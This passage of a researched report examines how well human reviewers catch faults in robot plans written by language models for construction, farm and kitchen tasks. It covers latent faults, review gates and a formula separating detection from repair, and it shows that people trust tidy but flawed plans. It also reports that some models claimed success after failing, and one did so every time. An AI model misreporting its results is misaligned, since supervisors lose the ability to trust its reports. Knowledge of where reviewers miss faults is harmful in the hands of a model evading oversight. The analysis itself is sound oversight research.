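Every mission in their test was therefore well formed. The researchers then read the missions to see whether they did what the request asked. All five missions that needed no spatial reasoning were right, including one with five nested "if" conditions. Of the six that did, all of which passed the syntax check, five were wrong. For example, GPT-4o couldn't trace the four corners of the orchard. The sixth was technically correct but poor, because the request was to sample as many trees as possible within 100 metres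 and the route covered about 17. *As You Wish* (2026) later added a formal check of a mission's meaning to this planner.

GPT-4o also used resources badly. Zuzuárregui and Carpin asked it to plan routes that visit as many trees as possible within a travel limit, without knowing exactly how much of the limit each leg would use. On maps with 40 trees, its plans scored 2.7 points for trees visited, compared with 8.8 for a conventional optimiser, and still exceeded the limit in 13% of trials. A route solver that adjusted the plan during the trip raised the score to 5.8 and cut violations to 7%. On maps with 20 trees, however, the solver scored no higher than GPT-4o and exceeded the limit more often (11% against 4%).

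*One For All* (Zuzuárregui, Toslak and Carpin, 2025) extended the planner to a robot arm. The LLM received descriptions of both the arm and the wheeled robot and had to choose between them. Seven of the ten listed missions succeeded. The failures included a request to turn the gripper left and a rerun of a sensor mission with five conditions that had succeeded in the earlier work. The researchers had since moved to a newer version of GPT-4o and revised the file format, so it is unclear why the sensor mission failed. Either way, a supervisor who has learned to trust a certain kind of mission can't assume that it will still work after a software update.

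The hidden prompt that developers write also affects how often a planner fails. Rathy, Brandal and Khaksar, in *Towards Human-Robot Interaction in Agriculture Using Large Language Models*, told a simulated farm robot to "Move in a triangle pattern" and varied only this prompt. The robot succeeded in all five runs with a prompt to write a short list of steps, and in all five with a prompt to reason about the shape first. With a prompt that contained worked examples, such as a square, it succeeded in one run out of five. It often made the 90-degree turns of a square or stopped after one or two sides. A failure rate therefore applies to the whole system, and developers can change it without changing the model.

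### What newer models get wrong

The most detailed test of newer models is set in a kitchen. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six LLMs to turn 100 recipes into robot plans, which needed about 27 actions on average. A program then ran each plan line by line and tracked the state of every object, including what it had touched. Between 83% and 89% of the plans from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had at least one fault.

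Many of these faults would only stall the robot. For example, the simulated robot can hold only one thing at a time, but the models often had it reach for an egg while it was holding a bowl. Lu and colleagues call such faults immediate because the robot detects them at once. Latent faults produce no error message. For example, if the robot cuts raw chicken on a board and then chops salad on it, every action succeeds but the meal is dangerous. Between 29% and 56% of the three models' plans had a latent fault, and 20% to 28% had one that no later action could undo. The last range is the most relevant to a building site, although a kitchen with hygiene rules may be a harder or easier test than a site with buried cables.

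When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own draft against a checklist, the share of plans with any fault fell from 87% to 65%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 89% to 56%. Asking the models to predict the effect of each action before writing the action down lowered the shares to 46% and 48%, respectively. But with either method, irreversible faults remained in 14% of GPT-5.4's plans and 16% of Claude's. Weaker models gained little from reviewing their drafts. This fits the results for Naderi and colleagues' editor, since a checker inside the planner can catch what it can infer from the text.

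In other tests, success varied with the task. *MineCEraft* (2026) tested models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro on 723 building tasks in Minecraft. No model met every criterion on more than 40% of the tasks, though LLMs could beat human participants when a spatial problem could be reduced to a formula. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) had GPT-5 write plans for systems with several interacting parts, and a separate tool turned the plans into machine control. The tool found a workable control for 91.4% of the missions, and in 87.9% of missions the control also did what the user had asked. About one in 26 workable results therefore didn't do what the user had asked, and a feasibility check couldn't detect this.

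Some failures have more to do with missing information than with reasoning. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested robot navigation in an office and on a real construction site. Giving the system the building's blueprints raised task success from 13.0% to 72.2%. Giving it the work schedule stopped the robot from entering zones that were strictly off limits.

All of these models have newer successors, which would probably do better. But the failure rates vary so widely that a site manager can't apply the rate from one test to another planner, or even to the same planner with a different map.

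### Planners that decide as they go

The planners described so far write a whole plan before the robot moves. Others choose one action, carry it out, look at the result and choose the next. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan this way, using a method called ReAct, immediate faults fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent faults rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The robot gets an error message when its hand is full but not when the chopping board is dirty, and the extra actions it takes to recover from errors create more chances for latent faults.

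*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this type, built at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence using OpenAI's o3. The researchers ran it on a real wheeled robot arm that moved tools between three tables and, after about a day of adaptation, on a simulated farm robot. The paper describes seven experiments without giving success rates, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

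In one experiment, the robot had to carry a box to a table that it had to inspect before using. Looking at the table while holding the box would have tipped out the contents, so the robot inspected the table before picking up the box. On the simulated farm, it scanned five locations without trouble. But it sometimes put things down without checking for free space, even though its prompt required the check. When a user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with", it chose a small screwdriver over a power drill, despite a warning in the prompt that the screwdriver was harder to grasp. The planned arm movement would have hit the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop.

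Reviewing the written plan probably would not have prevented that, because "pick up the screwdriver" is a reasonable step. The danger appeared only when other software turned the step into a movement. The simulated farm robot had a similar weakness. It returned to charge when its battery ran low, but it detected a low battery only between actions. If the battery ran low just after the robot started a long drive, it would keep driving away from its charger until it reached its destination.

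A correct plan can still fail for reasons unrelated to planning. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot received ten correct plans and completed six. In the other four runs, it failed to recognise an object or person or lost track of its own position, problems that reviewing the plans would not have caught.

A supervisor also cannot rely on the planner to report failure. In *From Language to Action* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial, but each of the other models sometimes reported success after failing. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time.

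Errors like these can build up over a long job. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* compared nine kinds of AI agent on tasks ranging from single operations to a full season, in an environment built from a research farm's process models, machinery workflows and past records. Over a season, agents without advice from human experts harvested 34% less than the human benchmark. With that advice, they harvested 7% less. Advice from an LLM acting as the expert also helped, but less. These percentages measure lost crops, not how often plans were faulty. They matter for oversight because a bad decision in spring may not show until harvest, when stopping the machines can't undo the damage.

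### Five faults, from the easiest to see to the hardest

A reviewer is most likely to catch a fault that shows up early and in plain words. The faults below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to catch.

1. Misread intent. The single-agent painter stained the wall instead of the plywood. This fault is visible in the action sequence to anyone who knows what the user meant, which often makes the user the best reviewer.
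2. Missing step. GPT-5.4 planned a bacon-and-egg dish and left the stove on. The action sequence is again the first place to look, but the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In a system like Lima and colleagues', which chooses its actions one at a time, a missing check of the table may not show until the arm comes down.
3. Wrong order. In the same recipe, the robot picks up raw bacon at step 14 and bread at step 46, without washing in between. Both steps belong in the plan. The fault is visible in the action sequence, but only to a reader who still remembers the bacon 32 steps later.
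4. Missing wait. Without human correction, gpt-oss:120b, an open model from OpenAI, completed none of the 15 jobs in which an excavator and trucks had to work together. Tsutsumi and colleagues link its poor results to trouble working out which machine must wait for which. A reviewer can look for missing waits in the conditions of the action sequence. If the LLM drops a wait later, while writing the behaviour trees, the fault first appears there, and a simulation would reveal it as a collision or a deadlock.
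5. Impossible location. The painter plans contained positions that the planner had made up. An invented coordinate looks like any other number in the code, so it becomes visible only when someone plots it on a map or runs a simulation. Otherwise the first sign is a machine in the wrong place.

Stronger models clearly omit fewer waits. With the same limited help from a person, gpt-oss:120b succeeded on 7% of the coordinated jobs, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93%. Claude's one failure was hard to overlook because the model reached its output limit before it had written all the behaviour trees for an action sequence of more than 30 lines. Immediate faults have also become rarer. In the kitchen test, the three open models averaged 4.91 per plan and the three commercial ones averaged 2.12.

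Planners will probably keep misreading intent to some degree, because the fault is often in the request, as with the foreman's two tips. It is harder to judge whether they will keep getting locations wrong. The orchard failures come from GPT-4o, and a current model might trace the four corners easily, but it would still have to guess any position missing from its map. The blueprint results suggest that better site data would help more with missing positions than another reviewer would.

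Silent omissions and wrong orders have been harder to eliminate. GPT-5.4 left a latent fault in 56% of its kitchen plans, slightly more than the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B, at 52%. Latent faults made up about 23% of all faults in the open models' plans and 30% in the commercial models' plans. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the effect of each action first, the total number of faults fell sharply, but 39% of the remaining faults were latent. A person reviewing a better planner's work will thus find fewer faults, but a larger share of them will look correct in the written plan and trigger no alarm when the machine runs.

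## Trials in which a person corrected the plan

A supervisor must notice the fault in a plan, and then the supervisor or the planner must fix it. Most trials of human correction have measured these two steps together or tested only the fix, so their high success rates are weaker evidence for oversight than they seem.

Tsutsumi and colleagues ran the trial that most closely resembles work on a building site. In simulation, they gave their system 30 earthmoving instructions, 15 for a single machine and 15 that needed several machines to work together. The system had two review gates. At the first, a user could read the action sequence and type one comment, and the LLM then rewrote the sequence. At the second, the user could do the same for the behaviour trees. Any fault that neither review corrected stayed in the plan, as did any new fault introduced by the last rewrite.

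| Planner | One machine, no correction | One machine, with correction | Coordinated, no correction | Coordinated, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | no run reported | 15 of 15 | no run reported | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no run reported | 15 of 15 | no run reported | 14 of 15 |

With gpt-oss:120b, the user's corrections raised success on single-machine jobs from 40% to 93%. If the same nine jobs went wrong at first in both runs, the corrections fixed eight of them. On coordinated jobs, they fixed one of 15. The samples are small, so these results are compatible with true rates of 52% to almost 100% for single-machine jobs and up to 32% for coordinated jobs. The ranges don't overlap, so the corrections almost certainly helped more with single-machine jobs.

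The two stronger models succeeded on nearly everything, but without an uncorrected run for comparison, it is unknown how much the user's corrections at the review gates contributed. Both models may have written 14 good coordinated plans unaided, or the user may have fixed most of them. A site manager would need to know which to decide whether to pay for a reviewer.

### Two rates inside one number

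A simple formula separates the parts of a reviewer's contribution. Let s₀ be the success rate without review, d the detection rate, r the repair rate, and h the share of sound plans that a needless correction spoils. The success rate with review is then

s₁ = s₀ + (1 − s₀)dr − s₀h.

If needless corrections do no harm (h = 0), the single-machine results for gpt-oss:120b give dr = 8/9, or 0.89. Neither rate can be above one, so detection and repair must each have been at least 89%. The coordinated results give dr = 1/15, or 0.07, which is harder to interpret. The user may have noticed only one fault in 15 and got it fixed, or noticed all 15 while the model failed to repair 14 of them. Poor detection calls for a better-trained reviewer or a clearer display, while poor repair calls for a better model or for letting the user edit the faulty line instead of describing it to the LLM.

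Failed repair is probably the main cause here. Users noticed most of the faults in single-machine plans, and missing waits were this model's weak point. A coordinated plan may lack several waits, and a comment that supplies one doesn't fix the others. Coordinated plans are also harder to read, so users may have noticed a smaller share of the faults.

Luck may explain part of the gain on single-machine jobs. *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of users inspecting and editing robot plans, found that six participants were frustrated because LLMs can write different plans in response to similar wording. If each new attempt by gpt-oss:120b had the same 40% chance of being right, whatever the user typed, answering every faulty plan with "try again" would raise success to 64% after one retry and 78% after two, or about 12 jobs in 15. The user in the trial got 14. This assumption overstates the benefit of retrying,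 because the model will often fail again on a job it has already failed, and only the trees are redone after the second comment. But without a comparison group limited to "try again", it is hard to know how much the content of the corrections mattered. Retrying would also not help a model that never succeeds, which fits the coordinated results.

### Reading the trees

The reader has much more to do at the second gate than at the first. At two seconds a node, reading the 76 to 99 nodes of a typical coordinated job would take about three minutes, not counting the time needed to compare the trees with the action sequence.

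Making that comparison takes judgement. In the field test with a real excavator and dump truck, the truck's last two steps in the action sequence had different conditions, because only one of them required the excavator to be in its resting pose. GPT-5 merged the two steps into a single block when it wrote the truck's behaviour tree. Tsutsumi and colleagues explain that this caused no problem, since the excavator had already finished its work by then. A careful reviewer would have found the mismatch and had to work out that it was harmless.

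On a longer job, if the excavator had gone on to load a second truck, its "at rest" flag would have turned false, and a merged block that still checked the flag could have halted the first truck for no reason. Rejecting every mismatch will therefore raise false alarms, but a reviewer who learns to ignore mismatches will eventually miss a real fault.

The field test is weak evidence for human review because the group had already done much the same job without it. *ROS2-TMS for Construction*, a December 2025 conference paper by Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues, describes a version of the system with no review step. GPT-5 planned the digging, loading and dumping. The plan worked in a simulator, and a test with real machines also succeeded. The group next wanted to add a function to check the trees for safety in a simulator and correct any that failed.

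### Twelve graphs, all of them faulty

A plan might be easier to check as a graph than as a list or XML. Wang, Xiao and colleagues built a review step on this idea in *A Human-in-the-Loop DAG Refinement Framework*. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is here a task graph whose arrows never form a loop. The screen shows the first task in red, the last in purple and those between in orange. A panel beside each task lists its steps, the type of machine and the objects involved. If something looks wrong, the operator types a comment and the LLM redraws the graph. Nothing goes to the machines until the operator sends it.

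To test the gate, the researchers picked 12 cases with dependency errors, meaning that tasks were in the wrong order or a task didn't wait for another. An operator had up to three rounds of dialogue to get a valid graph. All 12 repairs succeeded with both planners, taking an average of 1.42 rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 1.17 with GPT-4.1.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts don't show that the arrangement repairs nearly every fault. If its true repair rate were 90%, it would still have a 28% chance of repairing all 12 (0.9¹²). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74% to 100%. Showing by the same standard that the rate is above 99% would take about 370 repairs without a failure. Running two models adds little evidence, because both worked on the same 12 cases.

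The averages also show how much the repair rate depends on the number of rounds allowed. Llama averaged 1.42 rounds over 12 cases, or 17 in total. Each case took one to three rounds, so between seven and nine of the 12 were repaired on the first attempt. For GPT-4.1, it was ten or eleven. If only one correction had been allowed, Llama's repair rate would have been between 58% and 75% instead of 100%. Reports of a repair rate should therefore state how many attempts it includes, especially since a busy supervisor may not have time for three.

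A bigger problem is that this experiment couldn't measure whether operators could detect faults. The researchers used only graphs in which someone had already found a fault. With no sound graphs in the set, an operator who objected to everything would never have been wrong, and the researchers couldn't count false alarms. Wang and colleagues conclude that their framework "effectively blocks incorrect DAG task plans" from reaching the robots, but they tested whether an operator and an LLM can fix a graph already known to be wrong. They leave errors of human judgement to future work, along with the case where the operator's message doesn't get through.

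In ordinary use, most plans a reviewer sees would be sound. *DART-LLM* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested planners on 102 construction instructions, of which 47 needed one machine and 55 needed several. Llama 3.1 8B got every single-machine job right and about 85% of the others, so eight or nine of its 102 plans were faulty. GPT-4o produced about three faulty plans. A reviewer who caught every fault but also rejected 5% of sound plans would reject about 13 of Llama's plans and about eight of GPT-4o's, and about five of the rejected plans in each case would be sound. As planners improve, most of the plans a reviewer rejects may therefore be sound, even if the reviewer makes no more mistakes than before.

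In the same experiments, the dependency graph helped the planner as well as the reader. When the LLMs no longer had to write one, Llama's success rate on the hardest jobs fell from 84% to 45%, and GPT-4o's fell from 93% to 85%. A site that introduces a graph display could therefore see far fewer sequencing accidents and credit its reviewers, even though much of the gain came from making the LLM write out the dependencies.

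### An older system that needed five rounds

*Large language model-based code generation for the control of construction assembly robots* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated correction of robot control programs written by ChatGPT in the GPT-3.5 era. The programs were for ten jobs, such as stacking bricks, laying floor tiles and fitting ceiling tiles. Four of the jobs were for fixed arms, four for arms on mobile bases and two for drones. ChatGPT first wrote the sequence of actions, then the code for each action. The user ran the program in a simulator, sent the errors back to ChatGPT and tried again.

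Only one of the ten programs was free of errors at first. Five worked after three rounds of correction, and all ten worked after five rounds. The initial programs averaged 2.9 errors each. Some were syntax errors or crashes, which the computer reports automatically. Others were wrong parameters or wrong actions, such as a missing step, and these don't necessarily stop a program from running. Wrong actions were the most common type.

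Luo and colleagues call this a "user-on-the-loop" system, but the user is in the loop, because the robot does nothing until the user has finished correcting the program and runs it. As with the 12 graphs, the result is mainly about repairing faults rather than finding them, since the simulator made faults visible and the user could compare what the robot did with the conditions in the original request. A foreman who reads a plan without a simulation has to imagine what the robot will do.

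A real industrial arm in a laboratory ran the final program for one of the jobs, a wall of 12 bricks. The code ran without errors, but bricks sometimes slipped because the gripper didn't have enough friction, a problem that corrections in the simulator had not exposed. Luo and colleagues also used the dialogue to speed up the working program, with a slight loss of accuracy (0.02 mm). On a site, a change like that would deserve its own review, since a request for speed can alter a step that someone has already approved.

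### The truck and the puddle

Wang and colleagues' other experiment reveals more about detection, although they designed it to show that their planner can adjust to new instructions. In a simulation, the operator typed "dump truck go inspect the puddle". The planner produced a graph with one task, driving to the puddle, and the truck set off. About 60 seconds later, as the truck drew near, the operator noticed that it was going to drive straight through the water. The operator typed "avoid the puddle before executing all tasks", and the planner put an avoidance task ahead of the inspection.

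This repair took only one sentence, but the operator noticed the problem late because the graph showed the order of the tasks and not the truck's path. The plan had a single task, so there was no order to get wrong, and the task's box looked complete because it repeated the instruction. The operator could see the danger only by watching the truck.

In principle, someone who knew the software well could have caught the fault earlier. In the earlier *DART-LLM* system, avoiding an area is a separate command, which marks the area as off limits on the map the machines use to plan routes. The dataset lists this command among the skills for inspecting a puddle. By that standard, the plan was incomplete from the start, because it lacked an avoidance task. But this omission is hard to notice, since a person would assume that a truck sent to look at a puddle will stop at the edge.

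Such expertise would have been unnecessary if the screen had also drawn the planned route on a map, because the reviewer could have seen the line through the puddle before the truck moved. The test therefore supports the claim that reviewers can catch only what their screen displays, but not the broader claim that people should watch as well as review. A task graph leaves out routes, distances and the positions of people. Some of this can be added to the screen before dispatch, but somebody or something still has to watch for workers who walk into the truck's path later.

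The hazard was also easy to catch, because the operator was watching only one truck, in a simulation where the researchers had put an obstacle in the way. An operator supervising ten trucks might have been looking at another one at the sixtieth second. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no detection rate for puddles or any other hazard.

### A supervisor who was never wrong

In HMCF, Li and colleagues' system for mixed teams of robots, one LLM assigns the tasks, and each robot has its own LLM that checks whether the robot can do its part. In the simulated trials, the software detected problems for the supervisor, and called them only when a robot's LLM disagreed with the LLM that assigned the tasks. The supervisor could reply once, with "yes" or "no", and couldn't add any information.

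The trials covered ten tasks in each of five settings (a house, a store, a restaurant, an office and a garden), with ten runs of each task, or 500 runs in all. The robots succeeded 92.4% of the time with the human supervisor and 88.2% without, a drop of 4.2 percentage points. When Li and colleagues also removed the robots' automatic checks on their own tasks, success fell another 11.6 points, to 76.6%.

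The supervisor prevented 21 of 59 failures. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the gain in success rate would run from about half a percentage point to eight points. The actual interval is wider, because ten runs of the same task are likely to succeed or fail together. In the garden, which needed the most steps, the supervisor did not change the success rate, although the robots finished in slightly fewer steps. Li and colleagues' headline figure of a 4.76% improvement over existing methods appears to be the same gain from the supervisor, expressed as a ratio (0.924/0.882).

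The supervisor was a robotics expert who knew the simulator, and every answer was correct. Li and colleagues argue that assuming correct answers is reasonable because people who can see the whole scene generally understand such simple tasks. It also makes the 4.2-point gain close to a best case for this arrangement. A foreman who sometimes answered wrongly would add less, and enough wrong answers would make the robots perform worse than they would without help.

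Even with a perfect supervisor, 38 of 500 runs failed. The software consults the supervisor only when the two LLMs disagree, so when they agree on a bad assignment, the supervisor has no chance to correct it. Systems in which a single planner requests help when its confidence is low have the same weakness. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, and two copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

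### Help with the work instead of the plan

In a laboratory test of HMCF with real robots, the supervisor gave physical help but didn't correct a plan. Two wheeled rovers and a robot dog had to find all the apples in a room. When the small rover met an obstacle it couldn't get past, the LLM gave its task to the larger one. The dog searched the tables and chairs. None of the robots could reach the apples, so they asked the supervisor for help. The team succeeded, but the test contained no faulty plan for the supervisor to catch.

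*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a more systematic version of this kind of help. The robots collected rubbish according to an LLM's plan. If a robot kept repeating an action that failed, the system asked a remote operator to take over, then told the LLM what had changed so it could plan the next step. The robots made more progress with this help than they did alone. But a person who can correct a machine can also spoil something that was going well, which is the kind of harm that h stands for in the formula above, and few trials test for it.

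### What a person at every step costs

Yalcinkaya, Couceiro and colleagues (2026) consider the question in terms of cost in *FORMIGA*. FORMIGA is a system for managing mixed fleets of robots and people outdoors, which they built into a project to help berry pickers in Nordic forests. In the test task, a cargo drone flies to a picker, waits while the picker loads the berries, and carries them back to base.

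The researchers simulated this task ten times in each of two modes. In the autonomous mode, the software chose the nearest drone and carried out the actions by itself. In the semi-autonomous mode, an operator chose the drone, typed in the coordinates and started every action by hand. The autonomous mode took 37.2% less time, and its times varied less from run to run.

That is a useful warning about requiring human approval at every step, but it probably overstates how long review takes. The operator had to type coordinates and press buttons as well as give permission, and a reviewer who only had to approve the next action would be quicker. The researchers also didn't count wrong coordinates that an operator might have typed, or bad choices by the software that an operator might have prevented. They conclude that the autonomous mode reduces the operator's workload, which is plausible, but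 they measured time. Staying alert with nothing to press may be more of a strain than pressing a button every minute. Researchers usually measure workload by giving operators a questionnaire or a second task to do at the same time.

The autonomous mode kept one human check. The drone didn't take off from the picker until the picker confirmed that the berries were on board. This is a good place for a check because the picker is standing next to the drone, already has to handle the load, and can see something the software can't detect. Confirming takes almost no extra attention, whereas a supervisor miles away would first have to work out what was going on.

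FORMIGA also uses an LLM to write new tasks as Python programs. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five example tasks and had it write 30 programs for each of five new ones. When they ran the programs in the simulator, 105 of the 150 worked. The success rate was 93% for the easiest task and 53% for the two hardest, and the model did worst when several drones had to act together. Further training on correct examples raised the rate for one of the hard tasks from 53% to 73%.

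Yalcinkaya and colleagues write that if the LLM invents a command in one of these programs, Python raises an error, which keeps the task from starting. This safeguard doesn't catch a program that uses valid commands to send a drone to the wrong clearing. Python also generally discovers an unknown command only when it reaches the line that uses it, so unless something tests the whole program beforehand, an invented command near the end might not be discovered until the drone is in the air. A person could review the code before it runs, but the pickers and fleet operators who use the system can't be expected to read Python.

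In forest trials in Finland, people intervened mostly to make up for network failures. In 2024, two of three valid pick-up requests succeeded, and an operator had to start several missions by hand because the picker's request hadn't got through. In 2025, five of six succeeded, and extended mobile network outages caused the remaining failures. Approval gates depend on the same connections. During an outage, a drone that needs a remote supervisor's approval will stay safely on the ground but do no work, while one that can proceed unless the supervisor objects will keep flying with nobody able to stop it.

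### What it would take to measure detection

A proper test of detection would give reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty plans without telling them which was which. For each faulty plan, the researchers would record whether the reviewer held it back, whether they named the right fault, and whether the planner then fixed it. For each sound plan, they would record whether the reviewer let it through. Some plans would run on simulated machines without review, and another group of reviewers could say only "try again". These results would supply every term of the formula.

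It is hard to decide how many of the plans should be faulty. In the *DART-LLM* tests, about three in a hundred of GPT-4o's plans were faulty. At that rate, a study would need some 3,600 plans to collect 100 natural faults, and reading them at two minutes each would take 120 hours. Planting faults in half the plans would be faster, but reviewers who meet a fault every few minutes will look harder than a foreman who hasn't seen one for a week, so their detection rate will be too high. Researchers could plant faults at two or three different frequencies and check how quickly detection drops as faults become rarer. This would still be a guess about working sites, but a better one than a rate from a test in which every plan is wrong.

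It also matters who reviews the plan. An expert who helped build the planner knows, for example, that avoiding a puddle needs a separate command. On a site, the reviewers would be foremen, machine operators and farmers, who know much more about the ground but much less about the software.

| Trial | Detection | Repair | False alarms | Reviewer's time | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsutsumi and colleagues, 30 earthmoving jobs | Only in combination with repair | Only in combination with detection, with one comment per gate | Not measured | Planner's time only | A user of the system |
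| Wang and colleagues, 12 faulty graphs | Not measured, as every graph was faulty | 12 of 12 within three rounds | Impossible to measure without sound graphs | Rounds of dialogue, not minutes | An operator |
| Wang and colleagues, puddle | One hazard, noticed after about 60 seconds of driving | One of one | Not measured | Time until the operator stepped in | An operator |
| Li and colleagues, simulated robot teams | Left to the software | Success rose from 88.2% to 92.4% | None, as every answer was correct | One reply, counted as one step | A robotics expert who knew the simulator |
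| Yalcinkaya and colleagues, drone pick-ups | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Total task time in each mode | An operator who started each action |
| Luo and colleagues, ten assembly jobs | Made easier by a simulator, not measured | 10 of 10 within five rounds | Not measured | Rounds of correction, not minutes | A user working with the simulator |

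## Experiments on how well people spot bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to a proper test of detection, though it used everyday tasks rather than construction or farm work. The researchers gave 248 people six plans that GPT-3.5 had written for tasks such as setting an alarm and booking a flight. Three plans were sound and three had a flaw.

### Six errands, three of them badly planned

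The participants were crowd workers with an average age of 32 who earned a five-pence bonus for every good plan and every correct result. The AI agent they worked with had two stages, much like a planner on a building site. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single simulated action, such as a bank transfer.

He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could only watch. Another could edit the plan before the agent acted on it, a third could approve, correct or replace each action, and the last could do both. Everyone also answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

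The flaws were easy to overlook. In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, and because the agent performs only one action per step, the sale never happened. Participants had been warned about this in training. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number from its last five digits. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step that none of the agent's actions could carry out.

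The following results come from the published figures for the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, so they all judged the same six texts. The last column covers the 63 of them who couldn't correct the actions either.

| Errand | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct results with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Faulty | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 16% | 78% |
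| Television repair | Faulty | 6% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Return flights | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the faulty plans and 13% of the sound ones, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants because a flawed plan didn't always fail. The agent usually managed the credit card payment anyway, so people who trusted that plan weren't far wrong. The currency plan is a better test because it failed every time nobody edited it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 84% trusted it. Participants also risked nothing by telling a researcher they trusted a plan, and people might read more carefully if they had to sign for it.

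He et al. attributed the misplaced trust to the plans' plausibility. The plans were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. The currency plan included a line confirming the dollar sale that would never take place. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Readers could see the fault only if they knew how the second stage would treat the step. A foreman would need the same kind of knowledge to predict what an LLM will do to a waiting condition when it writes the behaviour trees.

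### Editing rescued few bad plans and damaged good ones

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped with the currency exchanges, where correct results rose from none to about 12%. The rest still failed, even though the repair took one click on a "split step" button.

Editing made the sound plans worse. The researchers rated every plan from one to five, and the average rating of the three sound plans fell from five to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the errand and the group. In the alarm errand, correct results fell from 92% to 79%. Based on these figures, *h*, the share of sound plans that needless corrections spoil, is about 15% or more for the alarm errand.

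Checking the actions helped more consistently than editing the plan. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could approve or correct each action, correct results rose from about 5% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of these people still got the wrong trip. Across the whole experiment, about a third of the runs that started from a top-rated plan (235 of 717) produced a wrong result, and reading the plan more closely could not have prevented those failures.

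Over all six errands, the people with both kinds of control got 56% right and the people with neither got 54%, which isn't a significant difference. Those who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans, but their doubts didn't fall on the bad ones, where they would have been useful. People who knew automated assistants well were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out an errand correctly.

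The percentages shouldn't be applied to a building site. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one would probably handle all six errands. A foreman also knows the ground and stands to lose a day's work rather than five pence. But the participants' task was easier in some ways, because half of their plans were faulty and anyone can understand a task like setting an alarm. When better planners make mistakes, their plans are also likely to look at least as plausible as these did. The finding most likely to carry over is that people trust a tidy, complete-looking plan whether or not it works.

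### Coordinators on the loop and in the loop

The currency errand involved one person and one agent, but Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, studied people who supervised a planner that directed a whole team. In a disaster game on a university campus, pairs of players with phones carried imaginary casualties, fuel and uranium to safety before a radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter. The planner decided who should team up and where they should go, while coordinators in a headquarters watched on a map. It was an optimisation program, not an LLM, so its mistakes came from missing information about the players rather than from misreading an instruction.

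In the on-the-loop trial, the planner sent assignments straight to the players' phones. The coordinators could see the assignments and object at any time, but only by sending a text message that everyone received. They sent 147 messages in two half-hour games, but only 16 were about who should do what, and the players followed five of those. The coordinators said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the planner more than controlling it.

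For the in-the-loop trial, the researchers built a screen on which a coordinator had to approve each assignment before it reached the players. The planner proposed 45 assignments. The coordinators approved 34 unchanged and stepped in on the other 11.

| Arrangement | Assignments sent | Accepted by players | Completed | Targets brought to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the loop | 51 | 47% | 42% | 72% |
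| In the loop | 39 | 77% | 72% | 70% |

The teams rescued almost the same share of targets with or without approval, as the last column shows, so the completion rate is a weaker argument for approval than it first appears. With approval, the players did receive fewer pointless instructions, which is worth something. Fischer and colleagues also warn that the two trials had different players and that the phone app had improved in between, so approval may not explain all of the improvement even in the first three columns.

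The recordings show more about what the coordinators caught. In one game, the planner proposed pulling two players off a job because one of them hadn't tapped "accept". The coordinator could see on the map that both were already walking towards the target, and told the planner to leave them on the job. Review gates are meant to produce corrections like this, because the coordinator had information that the planner lacked.

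Another coordinator called the opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud, reasoning that the team should fetch the far ones first. Two players "died" and the team completed only one of the three. The software had accepted the changes because they broke no formal rule. The researchers suggest that the planner could comment on a coordinator's changes or simulate the outcome before anyone acts on them, but they didn't test this.

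The coordinators also sometimes approved assignments quickly, without discussing them, and so let through needless team changes like the one their colleague had stopped. Nobody knows how often this happened, because nobody had marked in advance which assignments were bad. The 11 interventions out of 45 are not a detection rate, because they include harmful changes as well as good catches and leave out every bad assignment they approved.

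Players in the on-the-loop trial could refuse assignments, a safeguard that a building site would lack. They rejected 11, ten of which would have interrupted a job they were already doing. A dump truck would carry out a pointless new order. However, the players also lost a good deal of time arguing about whether to change partners, a delay that wouldn't arise with trucks.

### Expert reviewers who stopped checking

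People who know how LLMs fail might do better than crowd workers. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 people from an industrial research laboratory, most of whom used LLMs constantly. The participants rated their trust in LLM answers at 3.6 out of 7 and said they usually checked them.

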